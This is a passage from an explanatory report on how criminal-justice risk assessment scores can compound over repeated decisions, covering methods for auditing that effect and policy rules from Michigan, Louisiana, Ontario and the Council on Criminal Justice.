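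Nagin and colleagues reviewed the research on imprisonment and reoffending and found that imprisonment had no effect on later offending or increased it slightly. This average may combine a decrease in offending among some people with an increase among others. Imai and colleagues make the same point about cash bail by dividing defendants into four groups: those who would not be rearrested with or without bail, those who would be rearrested in both cases, those whom bail would keep from offending and those whom it would lead to offend.

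Harding and colleagues compared prison with other sentences, whereas Camp and Gaes compared security levels within prison, which a prison's classification tool often helps to decide. They followed 561 Californian prisoners with the same assessed risk, some in a low-security prison and some in a stricter one. Both groups were equally likely to be punished for misconduct. This is evidence that strict classification does not make prisoners behave worse in prison, but misconduct there is a poor guide to what they do after release.

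Using data from 46 states over 30 years, Vieraitis and colleagues found that higher imprisonment rates reduced crime, while releasing more prisoners increased it. Prison could therefore reduce crime overall, by deterring other people or keeping offenders locked up, while making some prisoners more likely to offend after release. Of these effects, only the last can raise a prisoner's own later risk scores.

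These findings give little support to the idea that every prison sentence greatly increases a person's risk. They are compatible with imprisonment having a smaller effect on a person's behaviour and a larger one on their record, especially where former prisoners stay under close supervision.

### The Philadelphia regression

Laufer tried to measure the effect of longer sentences directly. He collected 12,066 court records from Philadelphia in 2011 and calculated a PSA score for each defendant. The city's judges did not use an algorithm in sentencing at the time, so the scores could not have influenced the sentences.

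He then used linear regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others constant. He compared people with similar scores, criminal records and current charges who had received sentences of different lengths. The outcome was the total length of any further prison sentences they received, up to two years after their minimum term ended.

| | All charges | Drug dealing only |
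|---|---|---|
| People | 6,215 | 1,473 |
| Later sentence per extra day of sentence | 0.129 days | 0.094 days |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| Variation in later sentences explained | 0.8% | 3.3% |

In the estimate for all charges, a sentence one year longer was associated with about 47 more days of later sentences. Laufer describes this as evidence that imprisonment causes crime, but warns that judges may have known things not shown in the court records.

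Suppose half of a group of defendants had serious juvenile records, which judges knew about but Laufer could not see. Judges sentenced these people to 700 days and the others to 300. Whatever their first sentence, the people with juvenile records would go on to receive an average of 82 days of later sentences, compared with 30 for the rest. The regression would show 52 more days of later sentences for 400 more days of first sentence, or 0.13 per day. That is almost exactly Laufer's result, even though the longer first sentences in this example had no effect on later ones.

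Laufer ran the drug-only regression because he was concerned that judges knew details of each crime that were missing from the records. It compares people with the same single conviction, but that conviction could cover both selling a few grams and running a supply network. The smaller estimate may reflect unmeasured differences in the first regression, or it may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

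The Utah researchers could deal with this problem better because they obtained every document the judges had seen, including the police accounts of each arrest. They used a language model to adjust for what the text said. Laufer had only case summaries, but he could have avoided relying on them by comparing defendants whose judges differed in severity, as Harding and colleagues did.

Another difficulty is that the follow-up period ends two years after the minimum term, so if it starts at sentencing, it is longer for people with longer sentences. They would have more time to be sentenced for older cases that are still open. But people in prison have fewer chances to commit new offences in the community, which would make longer sentences look less harmful.

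The outcome also combines behaviour with the court's response to it. Sentencing guidelines often require longer terms for people with a record. Two men could commit equally serious burglaries after release and get different sentences because one had served more time before. The regression would count the difference as an effect of the first sentence, even though both men reoffended equally.

Even if the whole estimate were causal, the effect would fade. A sentence 100 days longer would lead to about 13 extra days of later sentences. If those 13 days had the same effect per day, they would lead to fewer than two more, and so on, for a total of about 15 extra days. Those days matter to the person who serves them, but the effect is far weaker than in Laufer's simulations with strong feedback, in which chance pushes most people towards one extreme.

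### Following people from one score to the next

None of these studies follows the same people through several rounds of scores and decisions. Laufer wrote in 2020 that research on the effects of imprisonment had largely ignored repeated scoring. He quotes *Measuring Racial Discrimination*, a 2004 book from the US National Research Council, which found that few researchers had tried to estimate cumulative effects, partly because processes that develop over time are extremely difficult to model.

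The Dane County trial is poorly suited to the question because staff used case numbers to decide which cases got a score. If police arrested someone twice, the court might see a score for one arrest but not for the other. From 2020, people in both groups could receive scores.

Utah's design is better because researchers assigned each person to one group for all their arrests in the study, so some people had several hearings with scores and others had several without. Imai and colleagues have so far analysed only each person's first arrest. Analysing the later arrests could show whether the two groups' records and scores diverged.

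Singh and Castillo found that complete assessments in Catalonia were reliably available only near the end of a prison sentence, although Catalonia should have long series of scores. Researchers could often see the score a prisoner left with but not the earlier scores that might have influenced it.

For now, an agency can make only a rough calculation from separate studies. If a tool recommends cash bail for 100 defendants, its score would lead to bail for eight who would otherwise have gone home, at the rate in the interim Dane County data. If half of those eight cannot pay, four go to jail. If being in jail leads one of the four to accept a jail sentence she would otherwise have avoided, one of the original 100 defendants has two more PSA points at her next arrest.

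If this happened at each of five arrests, up to five people in 100 would have the extra points. The average score would hardly change, but those people could face stricter decisions for years. Only the figure of eight comes from data, and the result could be zero or negative elsewhere. In Utah, for example, the score led to less bail, so some people may have avoided a jail sentence.

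## How to audit for effects that build up over time

An agency can replace most of those guesses with measurements if it follows the same people through several scores and decisions and compares them with similar people whom it treated differently. An ordinary validation study does neither. An audit that does both has six steps, most of which need preparation before the tool goes into use:

1. Draw the path from a score to a decision, from the decision to the person's record, and from the record to the next score.
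2. Simulate repeated use on past cases.
3. Record every score, recommendation, override and decision under one personal identifier.
4. Secure a comparison group.
5. Fix the outcomes and the follow-up period in advance.
6. Report how people's scores move over time, as well as the usual error rates.

### Drawing the path and simulating it

To draw the path, the agency identifies which official decisions can change each of the tool's inputs. No decision changes a defendant's age, but a judge's decision to detain someone can lead to a jail sentence that adds two points to that person's next PSA total for new arrests, as in Daniel Price's case. For each link, the agency notes which database records the event and its date. The audit cannot check a link if no database records them.

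The agency can then test the path with a simulation. Laufer argues that developers should test their tools for unintended effects of repeated use, but his urn model doesn't include the rules of any real court. Zhang and colleagues' probation simulation is closer to what an agency needs. Its inputs include how often new people arrive, how long supervision lasts and how likely an offence is to lead to prison. After each simulated offence, the program updates the person's record, which changes their chance of offending again. An agency would add its own scoring table and decision framework, so that each new record produces a new score and a new decision.

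Even a small simulation can reveal a problem with the rules. Suppose a prison reviews each prisoner's security level every six months. Staff watch high-security prisoners more closely, so between reviews they report 30% of them for misconduct, compared with 20% of low-security prisoners who behave the same way. A report sends a prisoner to high security or keeps him there.

Suppose two otherwise identical prisoners start at different security levels. If one clean period is enough to move down, the gap between their chances of being in high security is 10 percentage points after one review and one point after two. If moving down takes four clean periods in a row, the gap is still 17 points after two years and takes five years to fall below one point.

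Nobody knows in advance how strongly a decision affects behaviour, so the agency should run the simulation with several values for this effect, including zero. If a gap persists at zero, the cause is the scoring table, the decision rules or the way staff record events, and the agency can correct these before launch.

### Keeping linked records

Each assessment needs its own dated entry with the version of the tool, the value of every input, the score, the recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any override. Staff should save the inputs as they stood that day, because many databases overwrite old values. Each person's identifier has to stay the same after a new arrest or sentence. If a prison gives people a new number each time they return, the auditor can't link the records from before and after the return, which are the ones the audit most needs to compare.

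Overrides can be so common that scores alone are a poor guide to where people were placed. *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* reports that, among people in the state's prisons in February 2024, staff had overridden 76% of 688 initial classifications and 58% of 3,399 reclassifications. More than nine in ten of these overrides were mandatory moves to a higher security level. An auditor who assumed that prisoners lived at the level their score indicated would attribute the effects of the mandatory override rules to the tool. Mandatory overrides therefore need a separate code from those that staff choose to make.

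### Finding a comparison group

Random assignment gives the most reliable comparison. To measure effects that build up, the agency should assign each person once and keep that assignment for all later assessments. Utah's bail trial did this, but Dane County's did not.

California's prison system also ran a trial that randomly assigned individual prisoners, described in Berk (2004), *Conducting a Randomized Field Experiment for the California Department of Corrections*. From November 1998, the department classified over 20,000 new prisoners, half with its existing score and half with a revised one, and researchers followed each prisoner for 24 months. The revised score separated prisoners by risk much better. A prisoner with 20 more points had 5.6 times the odds of misconduct under the revised score, compared with 3.2 times under the old one.

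| California prisoners | Old score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in Level I (lowest security) | 34% | 26% |
| Placed in Level III | 13% | 21% |
| Misconduct among those in Level I | 34% | 29% |
| Misconduct among those in Level III | 48% | 53% |

The revised score was more accurate, and it moved difficult prisoners to stricter prisons. This changed where misconduct happened but did not clearly reduce it. The published figures imply that about 36% of prisoners in each group engaged in misconduct overall.

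The research mainly required time. It took over seven years, about half of it spent on preliminary studies. Adding more prisoners required little new data collection because the department already recorded most of the data, although checking the quality of each record took a lot of work.

An agency that cannot randomise may be able to compare people just above and just below a threshold. In California, a score of 28 led to Level III and a score of 27 to Level II, yet prisoners with those scores hardly differ. Berk and his colleagues used a version of this method in their first evaluation. The method requires no change to anyone's treatment, but it measures the effect only for people near a threshold.

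Staggered introduction means bringing in a tool at different places on different dates, preferably in random order. Suppose assaults fall from 30 to 24 per 1,000 prisoners in the prisons that have the tool, and from 30 to 27 in those still waiting for it. The tool's estimated effect is then a reduction of three per 1,000, not six. This design suits an agency that cannot train all its staff at once. But the comparison ends when the last prison adopts the tool, so with a two-year rollout the agency can measure at most two years of accumulated effects.

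Where courts assign cases to judges at random, an auditor can also compare the later scores of people whose first case went to a strict judge with those of people whose first case went to a lenient one. This comparison is easy to set up, but it measures the effect of the judge's decision rather than the tool, and it needs many cases. If strict judges detain 60% of defendants and lenient judges 40%, a five-point effect of detention would appear as a one-point difference between the groups. As with the one-point gap in the urn model, detecting this difference would take about 39,000 people per group if the rates are near 50%.

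### Why adjusting for criminal record hides the effect

Without random assignment, auditors usually adjust for differences between the groups, such as criminal record. But if they use the record as it stands after the decision, they can remove the effect they are looking for.

Suppose a court detains 1,000 people before trial and releases 1,000 comparable people. Detention makes a guilty plea more likely, so more of the detained people are convicted.

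| | Detained | Released |
|---|---|---|
| People who gain a conviction | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Reoffend, among those with the conviction | 150 of 300 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Reoffend, among those without it | 140 of 700 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| All who reoffend | 290 | 260 |

Detention led to 30 more people reoffending because it gave 100 more people a conviction. An auditor who adjusts for the conviction removes that step from the comparison and would conclude that detention had no effect, since people with the same record reoffend at the same rate in both groups.

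A calibration check would miss the effect for the same reason. A tool that assigned a 50% risk to everyone with the conviction and 20% to everyone without it would be perfectly calibrated in both groups.

When auditing a single detention decision, it works to adjust only for the defendant's record before that decision. This is not enough when decisions repeat, because a conviction that results from the first detention is also a reason for the second.

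### Methods for repeated decisions

Suppose police arrest all 2,000 people again. Judges now detain 80% of those with the new conviction and 20% of those without it. The people they release reoffend at the rates in the table, 50% and 20%, and a second detention adds 10 percentage points to either rate. The auditor wants to compare being detained both times with being released both times.

A simple comparison exaggerates the effect, because the people whom judges detained twice are mostly people with the conviction. Comparing people with equal records gives only the effect of the second detention. The g-formula avoids both errors by working through the steps in order:

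reoffending rate under a series of decisions = sum over possible records of (chance of that record after the first decision) × (reoffending rate with that record after both decisions)

For people detained twice, this gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%. For people released twice, it gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%.

| Method | Detained twice | Released twice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 49% | 22% | 27 points |
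| Comparison at equal record | 60% or 30% | 50% or 20% | 10 points |
| g-formula or weighting | 39% | 26% | 13 points |

The epidemiologist James Robins published the g-formula, a method for estimating the effects of treatments that change over time, in 1986, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). With real data, an auditor has to fit a statistical model for each step, and *gfoRmula* (2019) provides software for this. The fitted models can show an effect where none exists, a problem statisticians call the null paradox.

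Robins created marginal structural models partly because of that problem. These models describe how the average outcome depends on the whole series of decisions. To estimate one, an auditor can weight each person by one divided by the probability of the decisions they received, given their record at the time. In the example, 240 of the people detained twice have the conviction. Their chance of a second detention was 80%, so each counts as 1.25 people and together they count as 300. The other 140 had a 20% chance, so each counts as five people and together they count as 700. The weighted group has the same mix of records as all 1,000 people whom the court detained the first time, and its reoffending rate is again 39%.

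The auditor must also choose how the model summarises a person's history. A common approach, given in *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022), is to count the treatments and assume that each has the same effect. In the example, this would give 6.5 points per detention, although the first adds three and the second adds ten. *Marginal Structural Modeling of Representative Treatment Trajectories* (2024) warns that medical researchers lose information in a similar way when they average a series of daily drug levels.

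Both methods rely on two assumptions, which *Non-parametric efficient estimation of marginal structural models with multi-valued time-varying treatments* (2024) sets out. One is sequential randomisation, which means that, among people with the same recorded history, each decision is unrelated to how they would otherwise have fared. It fails if a judge releases someone because a relative in the courtroom offers to help and nobody records the offer. The auditor cannot test this assumption directly, but a sensitivity analysis can show how much the result would change if an unrecorded fact had influenced the decisions.

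Positivity means that people with every kind of history have some chance of each decision. If judges detained everyone with a particular conviction, auditors would have no released people with that conviction to compare them with. A court that always follows its tool therefore makes the tool harder to audit, unless it randomises some decisions.

### Fixing the outcomes and reporting the scores

Before seeing any results, the auditor should publish which outcomes, follow-up period, groups and method of analysis the audit will use. Otherwise an agency could try several follow-up periods and report the most flattering one.

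An audit's findings can depend on which outcome it measures. Camp and Gaes's earlier study of California prisoners with the same assessed risk found no effect of stricter prisons on misconduct. But *Unintended Consequences* (Gaes and Camp, 2009) presented experimental evidence that placing such prisoners in higher security increases reoffending after release. An audit that measured only misconduct in prison would have missed this effect.

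Misconduct is also hard to use as a measure of a tool's accuracy, because security levels can change it. Berk found strong evidence that the highest security level in California substantially reduced misconduct. In Ohio, Long (2020) found no consistent effect of higher security, although a prisoner's initial level affected how well an assessment tool appeared to predict misconduct. A prison that puts the people it rates as highest risk in single cells may prevent the assaults it predicted and then conclude that the tool overestimated their risk.

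The report should follow the same group of people from their first score. Comparing yearly averages can mislead, because low-risk people leave sooner. Suppose 50 prisoners score 10 and 50 score 30, for an average of 20. If the prison releases 40 of the low scorers, the average among those who remain rises to about 27, although nobody's score has changed.

For people with the same first score, the auditor should report how many later moved up or down, how long they spent at each level, and how long those with no misconduct took to move down. Comparing these figures by race, and between people assessed with and without the tool, would show whether a gap was growing. The auditor should still report error rates, but van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a tool can cause harm even when its AUC holds steady or rises.

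### Michigan's classification pilot

Michigan's prison system was due to start testing a new classification tool at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026, according to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. The state holds about 32,000 people at four main security levels (I, II, IV and V). Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation, helped develop the tool. Reviews will use continuously updated data instead of data staff collect on a schedule.

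Michigan expects to predict future violence about 30% more accurately. Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement did not explain this figure or disclose the tool's inputs, whether staff can override the result, or how the state will check for bias.

A claim that a new system is "30% more accurate" could mean that it identifies 39 of every 100 prisoners who later become violent, where the old one identified 30. It could also mean 30% fewer false positives, or an AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.60. An auditor should therefore score the same past prisoners with both systems and publish the full results. Greater accuracy may not reduce violence by 30%, since the better score in the California trial mostly moved misconduct between prisons.

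#### From security level to parole

A higher security level means closer supervision, less movement and possibly less access to vocational training or higher education. These restrictions can affect parole. Michigan law (*MCL 791.233e*) requires parole guidelines to consider a prisoner's conduct and performance in programmes. As of 2014, the parole score also had a section on housing, and staff adjusted some prisoners' totals for security level, according to the Office of Legislative Corrections Ombudsman's *Parole Process* (2014).

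A classification score could reduce a prisoner's chance of parole through the security level itself, missed programmes, and misconduct reports that staff would not have written under lighter supervision. Under the 2014 rules, a total of 3 or more meant a high probability of parole, and the board could release most such prisoners without an interview. A prisoner who fell from 3 to 2 because of his security level would lose that possibility. If he then stayed in prison longer, he would also face more classification reviews.

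Michigan Administrative Code's *R. 791.4401* states that security classification is not a punishment. The audit should still count any delay in parole, because the harm to the prisoner does not depend on the state's reason for the placement.

#### Continuous updates

Frequent updates let a prisoner's level fall soon after his behaviour improves, but they also create more chances for one decision to affect the next. Auditors need a saved copy of the inputs whenever a score changes, and they should compare how quickly staff act on rising and falling scores. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification* describes a product that logs every override, starts a new review when behaviour changes and flags people who may be ready for a lower level. If Michigan's version has these functions, it would already collect much of the data auditors need.

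#### Choosing the comparison

Comparing Michigan's prisons before and after the pilot would be unreliable because much else is changing. The Michigan Department of Corrections has announced new programmes for prisoners, new technology for officers and extra training at prisons with more critical incidents (*MDOC Launches 'Safe Prisons Initiative' to Improve Safety and Security*, 2026). It also plans to add 870 high-security beds (*MDOC Adding Hundreds of New High-Security Beds to Increase Prison Safety*, 2026), which could send more people to high security even if their scores stay the same.

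Comparing pilot prisons with others is also difficult. Keenan-Kurgan (2026) reported in *Advocates* that prisons in the state's Upper Peninsula hold about a quarter of its prisoners but record nearly three-quarters of assaults on staff. They therefore have almost nine times as many assaults per prisoner as prisons elsewhere in the state. Five prisons there are also raising starting pay by $10,000 a year, which could reduce staff shortages.

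The best design would follow California's. The department would calculate both scores for every prisoner in the pilot and choose at random which one determines the security level. It would keep using that score even if the prisoner moved to a prison outside the pilot. If the department prefers to introduce the tool one prison at a time, it can randomize the order in which the remaining prisons join.

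A small pilot could not show whether the tool reduces assaults. Michigan recorded 355 assaults on prison staff and 527 on prisoners in 2025, according to CBS News (2026), a combined rate of about 2.8 per 100 prisoners. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction over one year, the audit would need about 13,000 prisoners in each group, even if assaults were independent events. Together, the two groups would include most of the state's prison population. With 2,000 in each group, the expected difference would be 11 assaults, which could easily arise by chance.

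The pilot could measure more common events sooner, such as changes in security level, places on programmes and parole scores. These measures would also help to test a claim by the president of the prison officers' union, quoted by News From The States, that many violent prisoners are at too low a security level. If he is right, the people the new tool moves to higher levels should mainly be those with serious misconduct. If it also moves up many people with clean records, the department should find out why.

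### Practical limits

Even a well-designed audit is slow. California followed prisoners for two years, and anyone studying reoffending in Michigan would have to wait until people leave prison. By then the developer may have changed the tool. Measures such as security level and access to programmes can reveal a problem sooner, but they cannot show what people do after release.

An audit can also miss arrests because people move. In the example of 2,000 defendants, 290 of the detained people and 260 of the released people reoffend. Suppose 2% of the detained group and 10% of the released group move to another state, where the auditor cannot see their arrests. If the people who move reoffend at the same rates as the rest of their groups, the auditor would count 284 people in the detained group and 234 in the released group, a difference of 50 instead of 30. National criminal records would reduce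 this error, but an agency may not have permission to use them for research.

A change in the law during an audit can alter convictions, sentences or release dates. If a trial assigns people to two groups over the same period, the change affects both groups, so the comparison remains fair, although the result may not apply to the old law or fully to the new one. The comparison is less reliable when prisons introduce the tool at different times, because a legal change that affects some prisons more than others can look like an effect of the tool.

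Small groups are a bigger problem for an audit of repeated scores than for an ordinary validation study. A prison might have 200 Native American prisoners at the first assessment and only 40 after six assessments, because the rest have been released. Those 40 would have served longer than most, so they would not represent the original group. The auditor can combine several years of data, but only if the tool and the rules stayed much the same.

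Linked records also create a privacy risk, because a file with every score, arrest and override reveals more than any one of the databases it comes from. Someone who knew the dates of a person's arrests could find that person's record even if it had no name on it. The agency can keep the file on a secure system, replace names with codes and stop staff from using it in individual cases.

The strongest ethical objection is to randomising people's liberty. California's prisoners learned about the experiment but had little choice about taking part, and those classified with the revised score were more likely to go to Level III. The department relied on a state law that allowed pilot studies on up to 10% of prisoners. The argument for the experiment is that the department did not know which score was better, and adopting the new one for everybody would also have exposed prisoners to an untested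 system, with no comparison group to reveal any harm. This argument holds only while there is real doubt about which score is better, and it would not justify randomly detaining someone whom a judge would otherwise release. A court can avoid that by randomising whether the judge sees a score and leaving the decision to the judge.

Auditors also need access. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that internal teams can usually examine a whole system, while outside researchers often see only inputs and outputs. With only inputs and outputs, an auditor can test how a missed hearing changes a score but can't find out what happened to the people who were scored.

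Access does not give an auditor power over the agency. In California, university statisticians designed the trial and analysed the data, but the prison department made every important decision. It had a strong reason to cooperate because legislative staff had accused it of withholding information and its future budgets depended partly on regaining their trust. The legislature also set aside money that the department could spend only on the research. An agency without such pressure can refuse to share its records or ignore a critical audit.

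## Rules for limiting effects that build up, and when to stop using a tool

An audit can show that a gap is growing, but the agency must decide what to change: the tool's inputs, how scores respond to progress, the legal force of a score, or the conditions for continuing to use the tool.

A 2019 report by the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and nonprofit groups, set out ten requirements for US criminal justice tools. They included training for users, records that let people contest a score, and monitoring after a tool comes into use. Two newer sets of recommendations turn similar principles into procedures and proposed laws. One is from a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, and the other is from the Law Commission of Ontario, which advises on law reform.

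### Inputs that earlier decisions helped to produce

A look-back limit stops an event from counting after a set time. The PSA reduces the points for a missed hearing after two years, but it has no time limit for jail sentences. With a five-year limit, Daniel Price's month in jail would still have raised his score at an arrest eight months later, but not at one six years later.

The time limit matters most when a tool counts every event. Suppose close supervision leads officers to record one extra violation every two years, and each violation adds a point. After ten years, a closely supervised man has five more points than an otherwise identical man under lighter supervision. If the tool counts only the last two years, the difference stays at about one point.

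The evidence for look-back limits comes from simulation. In Laufer's model, when a tenth of each difference faded after every update, the gap between groups levelled off at about eight points instead of reaching 63. A real limit removes old events all at once, so its exact effect would differ. It would also remove some old events that still predict offending.

An agency can also leave out items that its own decisions help to produce, such as a prisoner's security level or technical violations, in which someone breaks a rule of supervision without committing an offence. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical people on probation.

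| Earlier conviction | Technical violation | People | Reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| No | Yes | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Yes | No | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Yes | Yes | 200 | 100 (50%) |

A tool that ranks people by both facts has an AUC of 0.65. Without the violations, the AUC is 0.62. If the agency gives 200 places on a support programme to the people with the highest scores, 100 places go to future reoffenders with the full tool and about 88 with the reduced tool.

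Part of that loss may be harmless. If people with a violation reoffend more often because officers sent them to jail for it, the item partly measures the damage done by jail, and using it to justify more jail would add to that damage. But if a violation reflects a real change, such as a return to heavy drinking, leaving it out discards useful information.

The loss of accuracy could be small. Dressel and Farid's formula, which used only age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS, but they did not test the removal of these items. An agency should build its tool with and without each item and compare the versions on the same past cases. This requires records that cover people's time under supervision. RTI International, a US research institute, built such a dataset for a tool in Georgia, covering over 160,000 people who began supervision between 2016 and 2019.

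Leaving technical violations out of a tool's inputs may not be enough, because if a violation sends someone back to prison, the tool may still count the return as a new prison term. The agency therefore needs to check every input that a violation can change.

### Scores that progress can lower

The First Step Act requires reviewers to check that PATTERN scores reflect dynamic inputs. Singh and Castillo went further by building models in which rehabilitation could not raise a score. Neither rule ensures that a prisoner can reach a lower risk level.

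Suppose a tool rates anyone with 40 points or more as high risk, and completing every available programme removes 12 points. A man with 50 points can leave the high-risk group by getting down to 38, but a man with 55 can only get down to 43 and will stay in it. An agency could calculate the lowest score each prisoner can reach before release and publish the share who cannot leave the high-risk group.

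Rewarding progress can make a tool less accurate. If 100 men complete a programme that does not change their behaviour and the tool moves them from high to medium risk, they will still reoffend at the high-risk rate. The agency should therefore give credit mainly for programmes that have reduced reoffending in a fair comparison.

A tool that lowers risk scores for completing programmes will also keep high-security prisoners' scores high if their security level prevents them from joining. The Bureau of Prisons partly avoids this by counting prisoners on a waiting list for classes as participants. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) lists reduced access to programmes as one way AI can increase risk in prisons.

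Using the lowest score from many equally accurate models would protect prisoners from an arbitrary choice of model, but it would not help if every model counted the same jail sentence or security level.

### Limits on what a score can decide

Rules differ widely in how much a score may affect a decision. In Multnomah County, it affects only how intensively a person is monitored. Wisconsin judges may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing but must give independent reasons for the sentence. The Council of Europe's non-binding *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) covers AI in prisons and probation. According to Wahl, its guiding principle is that these services should use AI legitimately and proportionately.

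Limiting a score's legal force weakens its influence on decisions that could affect the next score. This works only if decisions change, and Wisconsin's warnings did not change participants' bail decisions when researchers tested them. A rule that removes an option, such as leaving detention out of the PSA's grid, is easier to check than one that tells judges how much weight to give a score.

#### Louisiana's parole rule

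A 2024 Louisiana law denies parole hearings to prisoners whom TIGER, the state's risk assessment tool, scores as moderate or high risk. ProPublica reported in 2025 that TIGER relies on facts from before prison, such as work history and age at first arrest, and does not account for rehabilitation.

One of the people affected was a blind 70-year-old man who used a wheelchair and had no disciplinary violations. He automatically lost his eligibility for parole because TIGER rated him a moderate risk, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вирішуватиме, у яких умовах тримати ув’язнених* (2026), which summarizes ProPublica's findings. A parole board could have considered whether he was still able to commit a crime, but the rule prevented it from reviewing his case.

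A fixed rule applies every error in the tool automatically, though supporters could argue that it also treats everyone alike and leaves no room for a biased or careless board. Nothing a prisoner does in prison can lower a score based on his earlier life, so the effect of one assessment grows with each year he might have spent on parole.

The Louisiana rule would probably count as a prohibited use under the Council on Criminal Justice's test. Under that test, agencies should not use a system to decide on someone's liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, unless they can fully remove the problem. Louisiana could remove it by letting the board hear any case and treat the score as one piece of evidence.

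The score rule mainly affects people whose offences took place before 1 August 2024, because Louisiana also abolished parole for almost everyone whose crime took place on or after that date. InternetUA reported in November 2026 that Michigan plans to use the tool it is piloting mainly to set prison conditions, whereas Louisiana's tool affects release.

### Reasons and corrections

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that staff record every override and the reason for it, and that agencies publish how often overrides happen. These records would show whether staff override the tool more readily for one group than another.

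But asking for reasons only when someone departs from the tool makes it easier to agree with it. Commissioners in Dane County who saw the score followed the recommendation in about three-quarters of cases, and a rule requiring reasons only for overrides would have left those decisions unexplained. A House of Lords committee found in 2022 that users of advanced technology in the justice system often did not engage meaningfully with its output, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI in justice system*.

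An agency could instead require officials to give a reason for every decision to detain, whether or not the tool recommended it, and to include a fact other than the score. This would take staff time, and busy officials may paste the same sentence into each file. A supervisor could check a random sample to see whether the reasons fit each person's case.

For tools that affect liberty or legal rights, the council also recommends procedures that let people challenge a decision, learn how AI affected their case and present new information. These procedures are broader than the appeal against a California parole score, which covers only errors in criminal history.

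A right to correct errors should extend to earlier decisions that relied on them. Suppose a clerk records the wrong date for Daniel's missed hearing, the extra points lead a judge to jail him, and he later receives a sentence of time served. Correcting the date will lower his next score, but the jail sentence will still add two points. The agency should list every decision that relied on the wrong score and tell the defence, so that a court can reconsider those it still has the power to change. This requires the same linked records as an audit.

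### The Ontario recommendations

The Law Commission of Ontario published *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) in October after hearing from more than 1,400 people, according to CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). Much of the project concerned policing, but one of its consultation papers covered risk assessment in bail, sentencing and recidivism, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Law Commission of Ontario* (2025).

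*Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) reports that the commission wants the province to make agencies disclose their AI systems, assess their likely impact and audit them continuously. A new law would also set risk categories and adopt a precautionary principle. The report's lead authors write that no Canadian government has yet passed a law on the use of AI by police or criminal courts.

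The Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview* also proposes a public registry and a dedicated supervisory body. Until that body exists, the Inspector General of Policing, the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency and other institutions would take on extra duties. The first two oversee the police, so Ontario would need to decide who oversees tools used in bail decisions and provincial prisons. An Ontario law also could not regulate the federal prison service, whose tools were at issue in *Ewert*.

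### The Council on Criminal Justice's recommendations

The Council on Criminal Justice wrote its framework for agencies that are buying or already using AI. It classifies any system that influences decisions such as bail, sentencing or parole as a substantial risk. Before adopting such a system, an agency should obtain an independent validation, compare the system with alternatives that don't use AI, and run a pilot of at least six months. It should then fully reassess the system every year. The framework is voluntary, and agencies may adapt it.

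Before looking at products, an agency should also explain how a tool would improve outcomes and what must be true for that to happen. In the same explanation, it could describe how a high score might make outcomes worse.

*Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces three case studies, based on hypothetical uses, that the Council on Criminal Justice's task force published in September 2026. One concerns AI classification in state prisons and, according to the council, covers safety, access to services and preparation for release. Its subject therefore includes how security level can affect parole, which an audit in Michigan should examine. A hypothetical case can help an agency think through that effect, but only records of real prisoners can show how much a classification score delays release.

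### Which recommendations could detect a compounding effect

Most of the recommendations would produce useful information, but few would show whether one score had affected the next.

| Recommendation | Source | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation | Council on Criminal Justice | Accuracy on one set of past cases |
| Yearly reassessment | Council on Criminal Justice | Much the same, unless it follows people between scores |
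| Pilot compared with current practice | Council on Criminal Justice | Short-term effects of using the tool |
| Logs of each use and override | Council on Criminal Justice | A compounding effect, if staff link each person's entries |
| Impact assessment | Both | Expected effects, before they happen |
| Public registry | Law Commission of Ontario | Which tools agencies use |
| Continuous auditing | Law Commission of Ontario | A compounding effect, if auditors compare similar people over time |

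An auditor who recalculates a tool's error rates every month is only repeating a point-in-time validation, even if the auditor calls it continuous auditing.

A six-month pilot is also too short for a small bias to add up. Catalan prisons plan to reassess prisoners every six months, so such a pilot would cover at most one reassessment per prisoner.

To protect privacy, the council recommends that agencies collect only necessary data, delete old records where appropriate and get new approval before using data for another purpose. An agency that follows this advice without planning an audit could erase a prisoner's early scores before anyone compares them with later ones. It should therefore name the audit as a purpose of the data from the start, and keep the records on a restricted system until the audit ends.

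### Oversight of tools already in use

Independent oversight can act before or after a tool comes into use. The Lords committee proposed that no technology should enter the justice system until a national body had confirmed it met minimum standards. After a transition period, the same rule would apply to tools already in use. Covering existing tools matters because many risk assessment tools are old, and the EU's new duties will not apply to unchanged tools used by public authorities until August 2030.

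The main drawback of approval in advance is delay, which could also hold back a better tool. Approval also comes too early to account for effects that take years to appear, so the national body would have to review the tool again once people had been assessed several times.

Despite having money and data, the Judicial Council of California concluded that it could not tell whether using risk assessment tools had increased or reduced overall bias. The legislature had given the courts $75 million to run and evaluate 16 pretrial pilot projects, but these began around the start of the pandemic, when courts cut bail to $0 for many offences, jails booked fewer people and cases slowed down. If each county had randomly chosen which defendants' scores to show judges, the pandemic would have affected both groups of defendants, and a comparison between them could still have been valid.

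The Judicial Council recommends looking for bias at each stage of the pretrial system, including arrest, booking and release, and providing lasting funding to combine data from different agencies. Together these measures could show how a difference at arrest affects later decisions, but comparing the stages only once would not show how people's scores change over time.

### Triggers and expiry dates

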